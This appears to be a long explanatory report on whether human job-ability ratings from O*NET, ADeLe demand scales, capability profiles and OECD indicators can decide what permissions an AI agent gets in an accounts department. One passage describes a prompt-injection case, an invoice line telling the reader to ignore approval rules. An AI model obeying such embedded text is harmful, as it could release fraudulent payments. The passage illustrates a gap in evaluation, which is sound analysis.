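In a 2003 study for the Social Security Administration, which the panel cites, Gustafson and Rose found that some scales consistently put professional work near the top, however difficult it was. They also found anchors that confused difficulty with danger. One high anchor for written comprehension was understanding a book on repairing missile guidance systems, but the danger of a faulty missile doesn't make the book hard to read.

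After analysing ratings of 809 occupations, Handel argued that the anchors at level 6, such as negotiating a treaty as an ambassador and arguing a case before the Supreme Court, were so extreme that they discouraged raters from using the top of the scale. The distances between anchors were also uneven, so a step from 2 to 3 might not equal a step from 5 to 6. This is a problem for anyone who wants to subtract an agent's level from the level a task requires.

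The importance scale has no anchors, so each rater decides what "very important" means. The panel concluded that the scale is useful only for comparing occupations with each other.

Suzanne Tsacoumis, who had worked on the ratings, disputed some of the criticisms in 2009. Harvey, a critic of the ratings, questioned analysts' ratings because analysts lack first-hand experience of the work, but he also thought job-holders were among the least credible raters. The panel recommended that the Department of Labor study the scales, compare them with alternatives and ask raters to explain their thinking as they used the scales.

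O*NET has since changed some of the scales. *O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*, from HumRRO, which employs Tsacoumis, describes work in 2021 to modernise and streamline the level scales for skills and abilities, then covers the anchors for knowledge and work activities. At least one extreme example has lasted a long time. O*NET OnLine's help page, *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, uses a Supreme Court case to illustrate a speaking level of 85 out of 100. New anchors may make the ratings easier to give, but they don't show whether a level that makes sense for people also makes sense for an AI model.

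### Predicting ability ratings from text

Expert ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have tried to predict them. The Council's panel suggested starting from existing ratings and using known relationships between work activities and abilities to calculate new ability ratings whenever job-holders update their activity ratings. That would save the cost of analysts but preserve any mistakes in the old ratings.

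Another approach predicts experts' ratings of the knowledge, skills and abilities an occupation requires from the text of job descriptions and task statements. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach*, an article in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, tested this on 963 O*NET occupations by training statistical models and checking their predictions on occupations left out of the training data. The average correlation with expert ratings was 0.74 for knowledge, 0.80 for skills and 0.75 for abilities.

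The result for abilities is good enough to be useful. Burgoyne and Reeder's figures for a typical ability imply that one analyst's importance ratings should correlate at about 0.76 with the average ratings of eight other analysts. The word-based models therefore seem to have done about as well as one more trained analyst. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different years and occupations.

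The researchers also applied their models to 229 occupations from a large organisation and got meaningful results, which suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of O*NET's wording. But the models predicted how important an ability is to an occupation, not the level required or how much a single task depends on it. In the accounts department, the same words ("payment", "supplier", "invoice") appear in tasks that need very different abilities.

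Language models can at least read a single task in context. Putka and colleagues propose prompts for O*NET that each contain a definition of AI, the task or skill to be rated, a definition of the rating and a scale with clear anchors. An organisation could adapt this design to fill in a task-ability matrix.

This is still a proposal, so it has no accuracy figures. Checking a language model against O*NET would be less convincing than checking a simple word-based model, because O*NET is public and its ratings were probably in the language model's training data. A fairer test would use new tasks, rated by experts who hadn't seen the model's answers.

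### Using the links to measure exposure to AI

Economists have also used O*NET's ability ratings to estimate how much AI might affect each occupation. Felten, Raj and Seamans published the best-known index of this kind in 2021. As Putka and colleagues describe it, the index starts from ten applications of AI, such as language modelling, translation and image recognition. People recruited online judged whether each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities.

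The index adds up these judgements to get an exposure score for each ability. It then averages the scores over the abilities in an occupation, giving more weight to abilities with high importance and level (Putka and colleagues call the second weight "prevalence"). If *x*ᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application *i* to ability *j*, and *I*ⱼₖ and *L*ⱼₖ are the importance and level of ability *j* in occupation *k*, then:

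Aⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

Exposureₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Iⱼₖ × Lⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Iⱼₖ × Lⱼₖ)

Take an invented occupation with only three abilities:

| Ability | Exposure (A) | Importance (I) | Level (L) | Weight (I × L) | A × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 96 |
| Number facility | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Manual dexterity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 32 | 148 |

The occupation's exposure is 148 / 32, or about 4.6. Weighting by importance alone would give 4.2. Importance and level are closely correlated, so multiplying them nearly counts the same judgement twice, and the abilities with the highest ratings dominate the result.

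The index was a reasonable way to compare hundreds of occupations before there was much data on how people used AI. In 2025 the consultancy PwC combined it with a measure from the International Monetary Fund to sort occupations into those that AI would automate and those where it would help people.

The exposure score provides no evidence that a particular agent is competent, because nothing in the formula refers to an agent. An accounts clerk's score would be the same whether an agent paid every invoice correctly or paid half of them twice. The judgements behind the score are also about whether a type of AI is related to an ability, which it can be without being good at it. Felten and his colleagues didn't claim otherwise, and described themselves as "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor".

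The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a method, which Putka and colleagues also describe, that is closer to a test of competence. It would convert the human abilities a task requires into levels on the OECD's nine scales of AI capability, then compare those levels with the ones current AI has reached. The OECD has illustrated the method but apparently has not applied it across many occupations. The scales describe AI in general, so an organisation would still have to measure its own agent.

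Averaging such scores across abilities can also hide a shortfall that matters for setting permissions. Suppose an agent is two levels above what a task requires in written comprehension and two levels below in problem sensitivity. If the two abilities have equal weight and surpluses can offset shortfalls, the average gap is zero. But an agent that reads well can still release a fraudulent payment if it doesn't notice that anything is wrong. It is safer to check each essential ability separately before granting permissions.

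### A recent study that still weights abilities

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, use ability ratings to study agents in particular. They cover 236 occupations and 4,577 task statements. Each occupation's score is a sum over its tasks:

Exposure = Σ (task weight × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

Workflow coverage is how much of the task an agent could complete without handing it to a person. Adoption is an estimate of how quickly employers in a region will start using agents.

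Gupta and Kumar scored AI from 0 to 1 on each of the 52 abilities, based largely on benchmarks. For example, written comprehension gets 0.95, mathematical reasoning 0.75 and manual dexterity 0.10. They then averaged the scores for each occupation, weighting each ability only by its importance. Some of the underlying results are from GPT-4, released in 2023, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

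A more basic weakness is that the average uses the abilities of the whole occupation, so every task in an occupation starts with the same capability score. An adjustment based on the task's wording then raises scores for work such as data entry and lowers them for physical or interpersonal work. Drafting a payment and releasing it would start with the same score, and the adjustment might not separate them.

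Workflow coverage depends on wording too. A task loses 25% of its coverage if its description contains a word such as "negotiate", and 30% if it involves legal responsibility. The keywords miss many cases. They flagged 13.8% of the tasks, but a broader set of phrases flagged 25.0%. Credit analysts, who tie for the highest score, lost no coverage under the keywords but would lose some on 4 of their 11 tasks under the broader set. Gupta and Kumar therefore treat their scores as upper limits.

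Judges and credit analysts share the top score, 0.47, for the San Francisco Bay Area in 2030. Gupta and Kumar explain that the judges' score reflects AI's technical relevance to legal research and document analysis, and that it ignores judges' constitutional protections. They project that 70.8% of the occupations will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2027, but none in Seattle. An agent's abilities are the same in both cities, so the difference comes from the adoption estimate. That estimate is useful for planning retraining programmes but irrelevant to whether an agent should have access to a bank account.

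### When an agent works in a different way

The hardest problem is that the links describe how people do a task, and better ratings and averages would not fix this. A clerk who matches invoices has to read them, compare the figures and do some arithmetic. It makes sense to test a clerk for those abilities, because a clerk who lacks one has few other ways to do the work.

An agent may have other ways to match invoices. It can send the arithmetic to a calculator, so its own number facility hardly matters as long as it uses the calculator when it should and copies the right figures into it. It can also compare two files with a short program instead of reading them line by line. An agent could therefore fail a test of number facility or perceptual speed and still match invoices correctly.

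The agent could also pass both tests and still fail at the task. An invoice might contain a line telling the reader to ignore the usual approval rules. A clerk would find this strange, but the agent might treat it as an instruction. None of O*NET's 52 abilities is the ability to tell instructions apart from the material being worked on, since employers can normally take that for granted. A matrix built from the O*NET list would therefore have no column for this ability, however carefully the experts filled it in.

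Putka and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about relying on abilities, even for people. In the model of job performance they use, abilities and other individual differences affect performance mainly by helping people acquire knowledge and skill. They therefore left these differences out of their proposed indices, which focus on knowledge, skill and performance itself. The argument may be even stronger for AI models, which acquire knowledge and skill in training and might do so without the abilities a person would need.

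If an organisation gives up on abilities, though, it can't count evidence from one task towards another and has to test every task directly. A compromise is to treat the experts' matrix as a set of guesses and check the important ones on the agent. For example, to check whether matching invoices depends on number facility, the organisation could give the agent two sets of invoices that differ only in how hard the sums are. If the agent does equally well on both, the link probably doesn't hold for that agent with its current tools, though it may return if someone removes the agent's calculator.

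## Measuring an agent on those abilities

Once an organisation knows what level of each ability a task requires, it needs to find out the agent's level on those abilities. Most published results for AI models are percentages of test questions answered correctly, which can't be compared with a required level.

### Why a percentage is not a level

An agent's percentage score depends on the test's mix of easy and hard items as well as on the agent's ability. An agent that gets 90% of easy calculations right and 30% of hard ones will score about 78% on a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, but about 42% on a test with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones.

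Real models show even larger differences in score. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how a small DeepSeek model scored on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question needs little reasoning, while hard OlymMATH questions need a lot. GPQA needs less reasoning than easy OlymMATH, but it also needs a lot of scientific knowledge, which lowers the score.

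A benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mostly measures whether a model can pick out the relevant details in the text. A firm that wants to test number facility could easily choose a benchmark that mostly tests another ability.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to the high jump. An athlete's 85% success rate is not much use to a coach who doesn't know the height of the bar. If he knows that she can clear two metres, he can predict that she will fail at three.

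### Rating each test item for demand

Zhou and colleagues measure how much ability a task demands with a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. They took 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and rated each item on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, and attention and scanning. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the applied sciences. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate rating shows how hard the item is to guess, since even an agent that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

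The length scale is relevant to office work. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, even though each addition needs no more quantitative reasoning than the first. An agent could have enough ability to process any single invoice and still make a mistake somewhere in a batch of 200.

Each scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could solve an item at level *l*, so almost anyone could solve an item at level 1 and about one person in 10,000 could solve one at level 5. Zhou and colleagues based this rule partly on education statistics and have not calibrated the scales by testing people.

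O\*NET's level scale runs up to 7 and has different anchors from ADeLe's, so an O\*NET rating of 4 for number facility isn't equivalent to an ADeLe level of 4 for quantitative reasoning. An organisation that wants to compare an agent with a task has to rate both on the same scales.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated the items, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, with three people on each, and discussed any large disagreements until they reached a consensus. Agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good, and no scale scored below 0.75. The results are encouraging, but the human raters also wrote the paper, and people who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

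Zhou and colleagues also removed more than a quarter of the items they first collected, mostly because GPT-4o flagged the question or its official answer as faulty, or because two language models graded an answer differently. They had already excluded tasks with several valid answers. These exclusions make the measurements cleaner, but an accounts department handles many ambiguous cases, such as an invoice that matches two different orders.

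It takes four steps to get from the ratings to a model's level on one ability:

1. Run the model on all the items and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Group the items by how much of the ability they demand. Keep an item at level 3 only if none of its other demands is above 3, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause.
3. Calculate the share of right answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
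4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

For example, Zhou and colleagues measured the Llama-3.1-405B model's knowledge of natural sciences on the 3,785 items that remained. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item to the test would have lowered its accuracy to below 40%, but would not have changed its success rate at each level or its ability.

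An ability of 4.3 means the model fails about half the time at level 4.3, which is far too often for paying suppliers. A manager should look at the whole curve of success rate against difficulty, because two models with the same ability can have very different success rates on easier work. The curves are steep for some abilities, such as attention and scanning, so models nearly always succeed on items well below their level. They are much flatter for knowledge of social sciences.

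### How well the ratings predict success

Demand ratings are more useful if they predict how a model will do on items it hasn't seen. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 language models. For each one, they trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance that the language model would get an item right, using only the item's 19 ratings.

They measured these predictions with two statistics, AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen item the language model got right had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

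| Items to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Using a model's overall percentage to predict its success gives an AUROC of 0.5, because the prediction is the same for every item. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the full text of each question. It did as well as the demand-based method on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It took around 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the demand-based method took about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

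Microsoft's blog post about the research, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. In a preprint of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

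The result for new benchmarks is probably the most relevant to an organisation, because its work will differ from any published test. An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for sorting work. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating each request as it arrives and passing it to a person if the model is likely to fail. An accounts department could do this with unusual invoices. But if an item the model gets right is paired at random with one it gets wrong, the wrong one will look safer about a quarter of the time.

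These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles. The statistical model learned from thousands of a language model's right and wrong answers and never used the language model's 18 ability levels. A firm with only a published profile would have to compare ability levels with task demands itself, and the figures above don't show how accurate that would be.

ADeLe also has few items at level 5 or above. The best models still got many of these right, so any ability score above 5 is an extrapolation. Measuring newer models will require harder items.

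### Capability minus demand

Psychologists have a family of models, called item response theory, for this kind of measurement. The basic idea is that success depends on the gap between a person's ability and an item's difficulty. If the ability is much higher, success is almost certain. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. In the simplest version, with *c* for the agent's capability and *d* for the item's demand, the chance of success is:

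P = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

Suppose an item requires an agent to check the bulk discount on an invoice, and the item has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning. An agent with a capability of 3 has a margin of 3 − 2 = 1. The formula gives its chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 1 / 1.37, which is about 73%. If the invoice combined several discounts and currencies, and the item's demand were 4, the margin would be −1 and the chance of success would be 27%.

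Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate an agent's capability from its test results. If an agent gets 73 out of 100 items right at a demand of 2, its capability is probably about 3. Results at other demand levels make the estimate more precise, and statistical software can give a range of plausible values rather than a single number.

With this curve, an agent needs a capability about 4.6 levels above an item's level to have a 99% chance of success. The first invoice is at level 2, so an agent would need a capability of about 6.6 to be that reliable on it. The margin depends on the steepness of the curve, which this version of the formula fixes in advance.

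Conventional item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from how a group of test-takers performed on it. This works for people because large groups of adults are much alike. AI models change so quickly that adding new models can alter the estimates for old ones. Rating an item's demand from a written description avoids this problem and also allows predictions about items nobody has attempted.

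### Matching six AI systems to 18 work activities

Prunty and colleagues, supported by the consultancy Accenture, combined item ratings with an item response model and a survey of workers. Of the studies here, their August 2026 report comes closest to covering every step from job analysis to a decision about an AI system.

They began with 18 capabilities from research on human cognition, such as working memory, planning and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want). They chose capabilities that nearly all adults share, which employers can take for granted when hiring people but not when using AI.

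Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated items from 22 sets of test questions for how much of each capability they demanded, from 0 to 5. The researchers removed items with invalid ratings, which left 19,535. Prunty and colleagues argue that language models are acceptable raters because they only apply rubrics written by people. The ratings could still be biased if a model underestimates the demands of items it finds easy, and Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the systems the researchers later tested.

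The raters barely agreed about two capabilities, so the researchers dropped them, and the profiles have no scores for either. One was attention and inhibitory control, which means keeping to the task and suppressing unhelpful responses. The other was prospective memory, which means remembering to do something planned earlier. Both could matter a great deal in accounts work, where an agent might need to ignore a supplier's demand for immediate payment or hold a payment until a credit note arrives.

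The remaining 16 capabilities were hard to separate, because an item that demanded a lot of one usually demanded a lot of several others. Prunty and colleagues merged those that tended to occur together, which left eight dimensions:

- Language, semantic memory (facts), episodic memory (past events) and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) stayed as they were.
- Social cognition combines empathy with theory of mind.
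- Instrumental reasoning combines causal reasoning with recognising what objects, people or information can be used for.
- Information integration and control combines working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and pattern recognition.
- Action planning and simulation combines planning, procedural memory, imagining future events and spatial reasoning.

Merging made the estimates more stable but less specific. For example, a low score on action planning and simulation could come from items that test planning or items that test finding the way around a room, and an accounts agent needs to plan but rarely has to navigate a room.

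#### The recovery test

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tried their method on 20 synthetic agents. They gave each one a made-up capability profile, simulated its answers to all the items, and checked whether the method could recover the profile from the answers alone.

The estimates recovered the shape of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated strengths and weaknesses. The overall level was harder to recover because the full model adds a constant to the margin. An agent with a capability of 3 and a constant of 0 therefore gives exactly the same answers as one with a capability of 4 and a constant of −1. The correlation between true and estimated overall level was 0.12 when each agent had its own constant and 0.98 when all the agents shared one.

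This solution makes the levels relative to the other systems in the same analysis. A capability of 4 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of success at a demand of 4, and adding another system could shift all the systems' scores.

Prunty and colleagues also used the recovery test to choose a rule for items that need several capabilities. The rule they chose lets strengths make up for only part of a weakness. But they used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows only that the method works if AI systems behave as the model assumes. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether AI systems behave that way.

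#### The six systems

The table shows some of the results for three systems from Google and three from OpenAI.

| System | Items correct | Average capability | Language | Information integration and control | Action planning and simulation | Episodic memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 3.70 | 5.03 | 4.90 | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 3.38 | 4.96 | 5.06 | 2.37 | 2.93 |
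| o4-mini | 61.8% | 2.88 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 3.23 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.0% | 2.75 | 2.22 | 4.19 | 1.34 | 4.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 2.79 | 4.93 | 2.21 | 0.03 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 2.58 | 4.07 | 2.91 | 2.31 | 3.06 |

Most of the systems were strong in semantic memory, language and social cognition, and weak in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. The two Gemini 3 models stood out mainly for information integration and control, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead in planning.

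Some of the high scores are well above the levels the items could test. About 97% of the items were at level 1 or 2 for language, and no item reached level 5 on any dimension. A score of 5.03 for language is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do difficult language tasks, such as interpreting a complicated contract.

#### The survey

To find out what work requires, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees of participating companies and people recruited online. They received 539 responses and kept 410 after excluding people who didn't finish, rushed, or scored below 50% on a quiz about the capabilities. The respondents worked in six areas, from warehouses to programming.

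Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 adapted from O\*NET, such as checking, communicating and analysing data. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper", picked the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most points for nearly every activity. Activities differed mostly in their secondary capabilities. For example, interpersonal work needed more social cognition and analytical work needed more pattern recognition. The company and online samples gave similar answers, so the broad pattern seems fairly robust. Some activities had little data, though, and the weights for coding came from only about 20 people.

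The researchers then calculated how suitable each system was for each activity. In the main version, the suitability score is an average of the system's capabilities, weighted by the points from the survey. If *w*ₖ is the share of points for capability *k* and *c*ₖ is the system's level, then:

Suitability = Σₖ wₖcₖ

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four systems had similar scores, and their order changed little between activities. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o-mini rose to third.

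### What a profile adds to an overall score

The profiles added almost nothing for someone choosing among these six systems. Ranking the systems by the percentage of items they got right would have put the same two models at the top. The full order would also have matched the ranking by average capability, except that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, whose averages differ by only 0.04, would have swapped places.

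The systems had different strengths, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on only three of the eight dimensions (language, social cognition, and action planning and simulation) and the lowest on episodic memory. It still came first for every activity, probably because of its large lead in planning. Respondents gave a lot of weight to planning and procedural memory, which both use the score for the same merged dimension.

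The way Prunty and colleagues collected the weights may also have made the activities look more alike than they are. The activities were broad, and averaging answers from people in different jobs hides what is distinctive about a particular task. "Checking", for instance, covers inspecting products, interviewing staff and making sure documents comply with regulations. The 18 activities also don't distinguish drafting a payment from releasing one.

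The researchers also tried a narrower version. They interviewed a senior customer service employee at one company about three of the job's duties, including informing customers about their rights, and calculated a suitability score for each duty. This seems more promising for setting permissions, but it relied on one person's ratings.

A profile is more useful when two systems have similar averages but different strengths. GPT-5-nano answered more items correctly than GPT-4o-mini and did much better on information integration and control, but much worse on language. If those differences also appear in practice, a firm might use GPT-5-nano to compare invoices with orders and GPT-4o-mini to write to suppliers.

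Profiles could also help a manager decide which tasks to give a single agent, because they can be used to rank tasks, unlike an overall percentage. Averaged across the six systems, suitability was highest for administration (3.47) and researching (3.31), and lowest for long-term planning (2.50) and using physical tools (2.43). But a high rank only makes an activity a good candidate for a trial, and Prunty and colleagues say that the scores don't replace one.

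The differences between systems are also uncertain. Six systems make 15 pairs, but for a typical activity only about six pairs had clearly different scores once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the profiles and the survey. An organisation shouldn't change an agent's permissions because of a small gap in suitability.

Newer models have overtaken all six systems, so the scores are no longer useful for choosing a model. The survey should stay useful for longer, since the demands of a job usually change more slowly than AI. An organisation could keep the weights and replace the profiles whenever a new model comes out.

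### Importance, text tests and missing tools

The survey covered how important each capability is, but not what level of it the work requires, so the suitability scores can't show whether an agent is good enough for a task. If language were one of an agent's relative strengths, the agent would get higher suitability scores for tasks that depend more on language, even if its language ability were modest.

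Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate examples of real work with the same rubrics they used for the test items. They chose the survey because most jobs have no suitable collection of examples, and asking employees to rate every task would take too long. An accounts department may be an exception, since it has years of invoices, orders and corrections on file. It could rate a few hundred of these for demand and compare the ratings with an agent's success rate on the same cases.

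Workers may also misjudge which capabilities they use. Respondents rarely chose metacognition or object permanence, perhaps because people use them without noticing. A clerk who remembers that a payment is still waiting for approval after it disappears from the screen probably wouldn't think of this as a capability.

The test items were nearly all text, with little long-term planning and no real use of tools. The researchers also tested each model by itself, whereas an agent at work has software around it that can make up for a weakness. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks things in the background, which in effect gives the agent object permanence. A payment system with a list of pending approvals would do the same. Tools can also create new ways to fail, such as opening the wrong supplier's record, and a test without tools can't detect them.

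An organisation should therefore test the agent with the model, instructions and tools it will use. Published profiles can help the organisation choose which agents to try. Better tests of the same kind would not settle whether abilities defined for people are the right things to measure in an AI model.

Capabilities also don't show how an agent will tend to behave. Prunty and colleagues suggest measuring traits such as risk tolerance and persistence in a similar way, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure these propensities. They may matter as much as reasoning ability when an agent has to decide whether to stop and ask.

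### Using expert judgement instead

The OECD has taken a different route, in which experts judge what AI can do. One early proposal came from Dorsey and Oppler, two researchers at HumRRO, in a chapter of a 2021 OECD volume, *An occupational taxonomic approach to assessing AI capabilities*. They recommend four steps:

1. Choose a system that describes occupations at several levels of detail, such as O\*NET.
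2. Pick a sample of occupations, such as one from each of O\*NET's 23 job families, that already have certification or licensing exams.
3. Ask computer scientists, industrial-organisational psychologists and workers to judge how well AI could do the tasks, activities and exam questions, and what level it could reach on O\*NET's abilities, skills and knowledge.
4. Compare the judgements at different levels of detail.

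Occupations have to be sampled because covering them all would take too many judgements. A typical exam has about 160 questions, so covering nearly 1,000 occupations would take around 160,000 judgements. Covering one occupation from each of O\*NET's 16 career clusters would take 2,560.

The last step addresses a trade-off that also affects permissions. Judgements about a specific exam question are easier to relate to real work but apply to only one occupation, while judgements about an ability such as deductive reasoning apply widely but may miss what makes a particular task difficult. If both led to the same conclusions, organisations could rely on the general judgements; otherwise, someone would have to keep judging each occupation separately.

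Dorsey and Oppler point out that their four steps don't include checking whether the experts are right. Checking would require comparing the experts' judgements with how AI systems actually perform in those occupations. The experts would also be judging what AI could do with a given amount of development, which may be very different from what a firm's current agent can do.

In June 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, the nine scales that Putka and colleagues describe as a possible basis for comparing AI with job requirements. Three cover vision, handling objects and the intelligence of robots. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, memory and knowledge, and critical thinking, which includes metacognition. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report, and 25 reviewed it.

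Each scale has five levels, each with a description. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 covers tasks that experts widely consider solved, and level 5 means performing as well as humans in real-world conditions. The ratings draw on benchmarks, formal tests and expert judgement. The OECD acknowledges that many of the advanced levels still have no adequate benchmarks, so experts have to fill in the gaps.

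In 2026 the OECD also used the indicators to compare AI's capabilities with what occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, while work that depends on judgement and social interaction had larger gaps. The OECD describes this as a measure of exposure, not a forecast of job losses.

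Expert judgement can cover abilities that are difficult to test automatically, such as creativity and social interaction. Levels described in words are also easier for a manager to understand than a capability score such as 3.7. But a panel of experts can't meet every time a firm updates its agent, whereas repeating a measurement with ADeLe or the method of Prunty and colleagues mostly takes computing time.

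An accounts department could combine the two approaches. Its staff could write short descriptions of easy, moderate and difficult invoices, much as the OECD's experts described levels of ability. They could then test how often their agent succeeds at each level, using past invoices with known answers.

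## Checking whether the ability scores are valid for AI

Suppose an agent answers 95% of the questions on a deductive reasoning test correctly, but its underlying model was trained on text that included very similar puzzles. The agent may have reasoned its way to the answers, or it may have reproduced answers to the similar puzzles. If it reproduced them, the accounts manager can infer little from the score about how the agent will apply an approval rule to an unusual invoice.

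This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Prunty and colleagues give tests of theory of mind as an example. A model might score well on them by matching patterns from its training, without working out what anyone believes. Testing the agent on new puzzles partly addresses this problem. If its score drops from 95% to 60% on puzzles written after its training, familiarity probably explained much of the first result. If the score stays at 95%, familiarity is an unlikely explanation, but the test might still mostly measure reading.

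Benchmark designers often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

Five checks seem worth making before an organisation bases a permission on an ability score.

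### Do related scores rise and fall together?

People who do well on one test item tend to do well on others that measure the same ability. Scores on reasoning items, for example, should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on vocabulary items. Ability scores for AI pass this check if the same groups of items correlate across AI models. They fail if the groups are different, or if scores on all the items rise and fall together, because a profile of eight abilities would then give little more information than a single score.

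Researchers use factor analysis to check whether the scores are valid for AI, treating each model as a person who has taken a set of tests. People's scores on nearly all cognitive tests correlate positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the single combination of scores that captures the most variation typically accounts for 40% to 60% of it. Psychologists call this the general factor, and they still disagree about whether it is a real mental capacity or just a summary of the correlations.

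AI models' scores tend to correlate even more strongly, but studies disagree about how many separate abilities underlie them. Ilić and Gignac (2024), Zhu, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) each found one dominant factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five, and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight.

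| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One dominant factor, with about 66% of the variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One, with 75% of the variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One, with 79% of the variance |

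Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues used a fairly lenient rule, while Zhu used a stricter one that keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data. Kearns also used the stricter rule and still found five factors, but he had far more models, which makes small factors easier to detect.

How strongly scores correlate also depends on which tests are compared. In Kearns's analysis of 19 sets of short puzzles, scores on two sets that both involve recalling details from a list had a correlation of 0.93, while scores on a set about sports and a set about who is lying had a correlation of only 0.11. Scores on similar tasks seem to correlate more strongly to some extent, as they should if they reflect distinct abilities.

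#### The dispute over the general factor

If children aged 6 to 16 took tests of reading, arithmetic and running, all three scores would correlate because older children do better on all three. This would not show that reading and running depend on the same ability. AI models differ in size and release date, and either difference could make their ability scores correlate in the same way.

The average correlation between Kearns's tests was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters. He argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size.

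Developers of leading models mostly keep their size secret, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared before adjusting for date, and 59.6% after. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. Newer models are also better at many things, so adjusting for date removes real progress too.

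The general factor remained after each adjustment, but that doesn't show that it resembles human intelligence. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call it achievement, meaning what a model has learned, and Krakauer reports that they found little evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems. If they are right, a model's high score on familiar material is weak evidence that it can do a task unlike anything in its training.

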